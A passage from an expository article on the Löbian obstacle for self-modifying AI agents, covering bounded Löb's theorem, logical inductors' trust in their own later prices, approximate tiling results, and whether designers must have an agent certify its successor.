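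This works in principle, but checking every string takes far too long in practice. Shorter arguments may exist for a particular limit, but the agent can't have a single argument that covers every limit. If a system proved that none of its limited searches, whatever the limit, ends in a contradiction, then by the bounded form of Löb's theorem in Duclaux and colleagues, it could also prove a contradiction.

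Hibbard also proposes estimating and minimising the probability that an AI system will fail, because proving that a system behaves ethically is so difficult. This gives up the certainty Yudkowsky wanted, and therefore the protection against risks that build up over many modifications.

### Trusting later probabilities

Agents that reason with probabilities can't simply copy the proof-based designs. A proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later, so a maker can let an untrusted program suggest an action with a proof, and check only the proof. But new evidence can lower a probability, so a suggestion backed by carefully selected evidence might look safe until the agent sees the rest. Yudkowsky argued that, for this reason, separating the program that suggests actions from the program that verifies them won't work for agents that maximise expected utility.

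However, probabilities make a weaker kind of self-trust possible. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor, the market that sets probabilities for mathematical statements, comes to trust its own later prices. Let φ be a statement and p a number such as 0.99. On day n, the inductor's probability for φ, given that its price for φ will be above p on some chosen later day, is at least p, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The statement can be a different one each day, provided a reasonably fast program can write out the sequence.

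A trading argument shows why. Suppose the inductor repeatedly valued φ at 0.8 in the cases where its later price would be above 0.99. A trader could buy φ for those cases today and sell it later for more than 0.99. The market would keep losing money to this trader, which a logical inductor's prices must prevent.

If tomorrow's agent opens the valve only when the price of S is above 0.99, today's agent can therefore be nearly 99% confident that an open valve means a strong pipe, even without knowing tomorrow's evidence. Löb's theorem doesn't block this trust, because the trust leaves some doubt and has an error that disappears only in the long run. The inductor's self-trust theorem also uses a fuzzy threshold, which gives little weight to prices barely above p. With a sharp threshold, it would fail for the statement "my price for this statement will be below p", which is false whenever its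 later price is above p.

The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, so an agent deciding today about one dangerous valve doesn't know whether its error is already small. The theorem is also about an inductor's trust in its own later prices, whereas a successor may be a different program. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, describes current work on when an inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust one representing the progress of AI.

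Trusting a later agent's probabilities also differs from trusting its choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* studies an agent that has to estimate which action its later self will find best. If the error in this estimate is at most ε, no self-modification looks better than the current design by more than ε. The same limit on the error must hold for every modification the agent could make, because modifications can change what it will later observe. The result doesn't show that the agent will tile, which would require the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learns. That remains an assumption.

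### Whether the agent has to approve itself

Recent work on self-improving AI often treats the obstacle as a fixed limit and accepts something weaker than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, claims that the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, and uses approximate trust over a limited period instead. That claim is too broad, because an agent that reasons in PA₁ can certify a successor that acts on PA proofs. The paper also attributes the difficulty to the lack of a faithful model of how the system processes inputs, makes mistakes and responds to its own modifications. Such a model would help an agent predict its successor, but it would not remove the obstacle, which arises in the valve example even though today's agent has a perfect model of tomorrow's agent in the form of its complete source code.

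*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) is about a separate limit on what any program can compute when it checks proposed changes to itself. It compares this limit with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. As with Rice's theorem, a designer can often avoid limits of this kind by using code that is easy to analyse, but simple code does not avoid the Löbian obstacle, which arises even for a two-line valve rule.

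Designers could also proceed without asking for the agent's approval. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, asks whether the obstacle matters if designers keep one level of the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become more powerful. The designers would then judge the fixed part themselves, and they could rely on stronger assumptions than the agent's own axioms. The agent with the valve would keep running tomorrow without first proving that this is safe.

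A fixed level doesn't settle every case. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that a sophisticated agent should understand how its beliefs will change, and should gather information because it expects the information to improve its decisions. Such an agent relies on its later reasoning whenever it decides to think for longer, even if it can't rewrite its own code.
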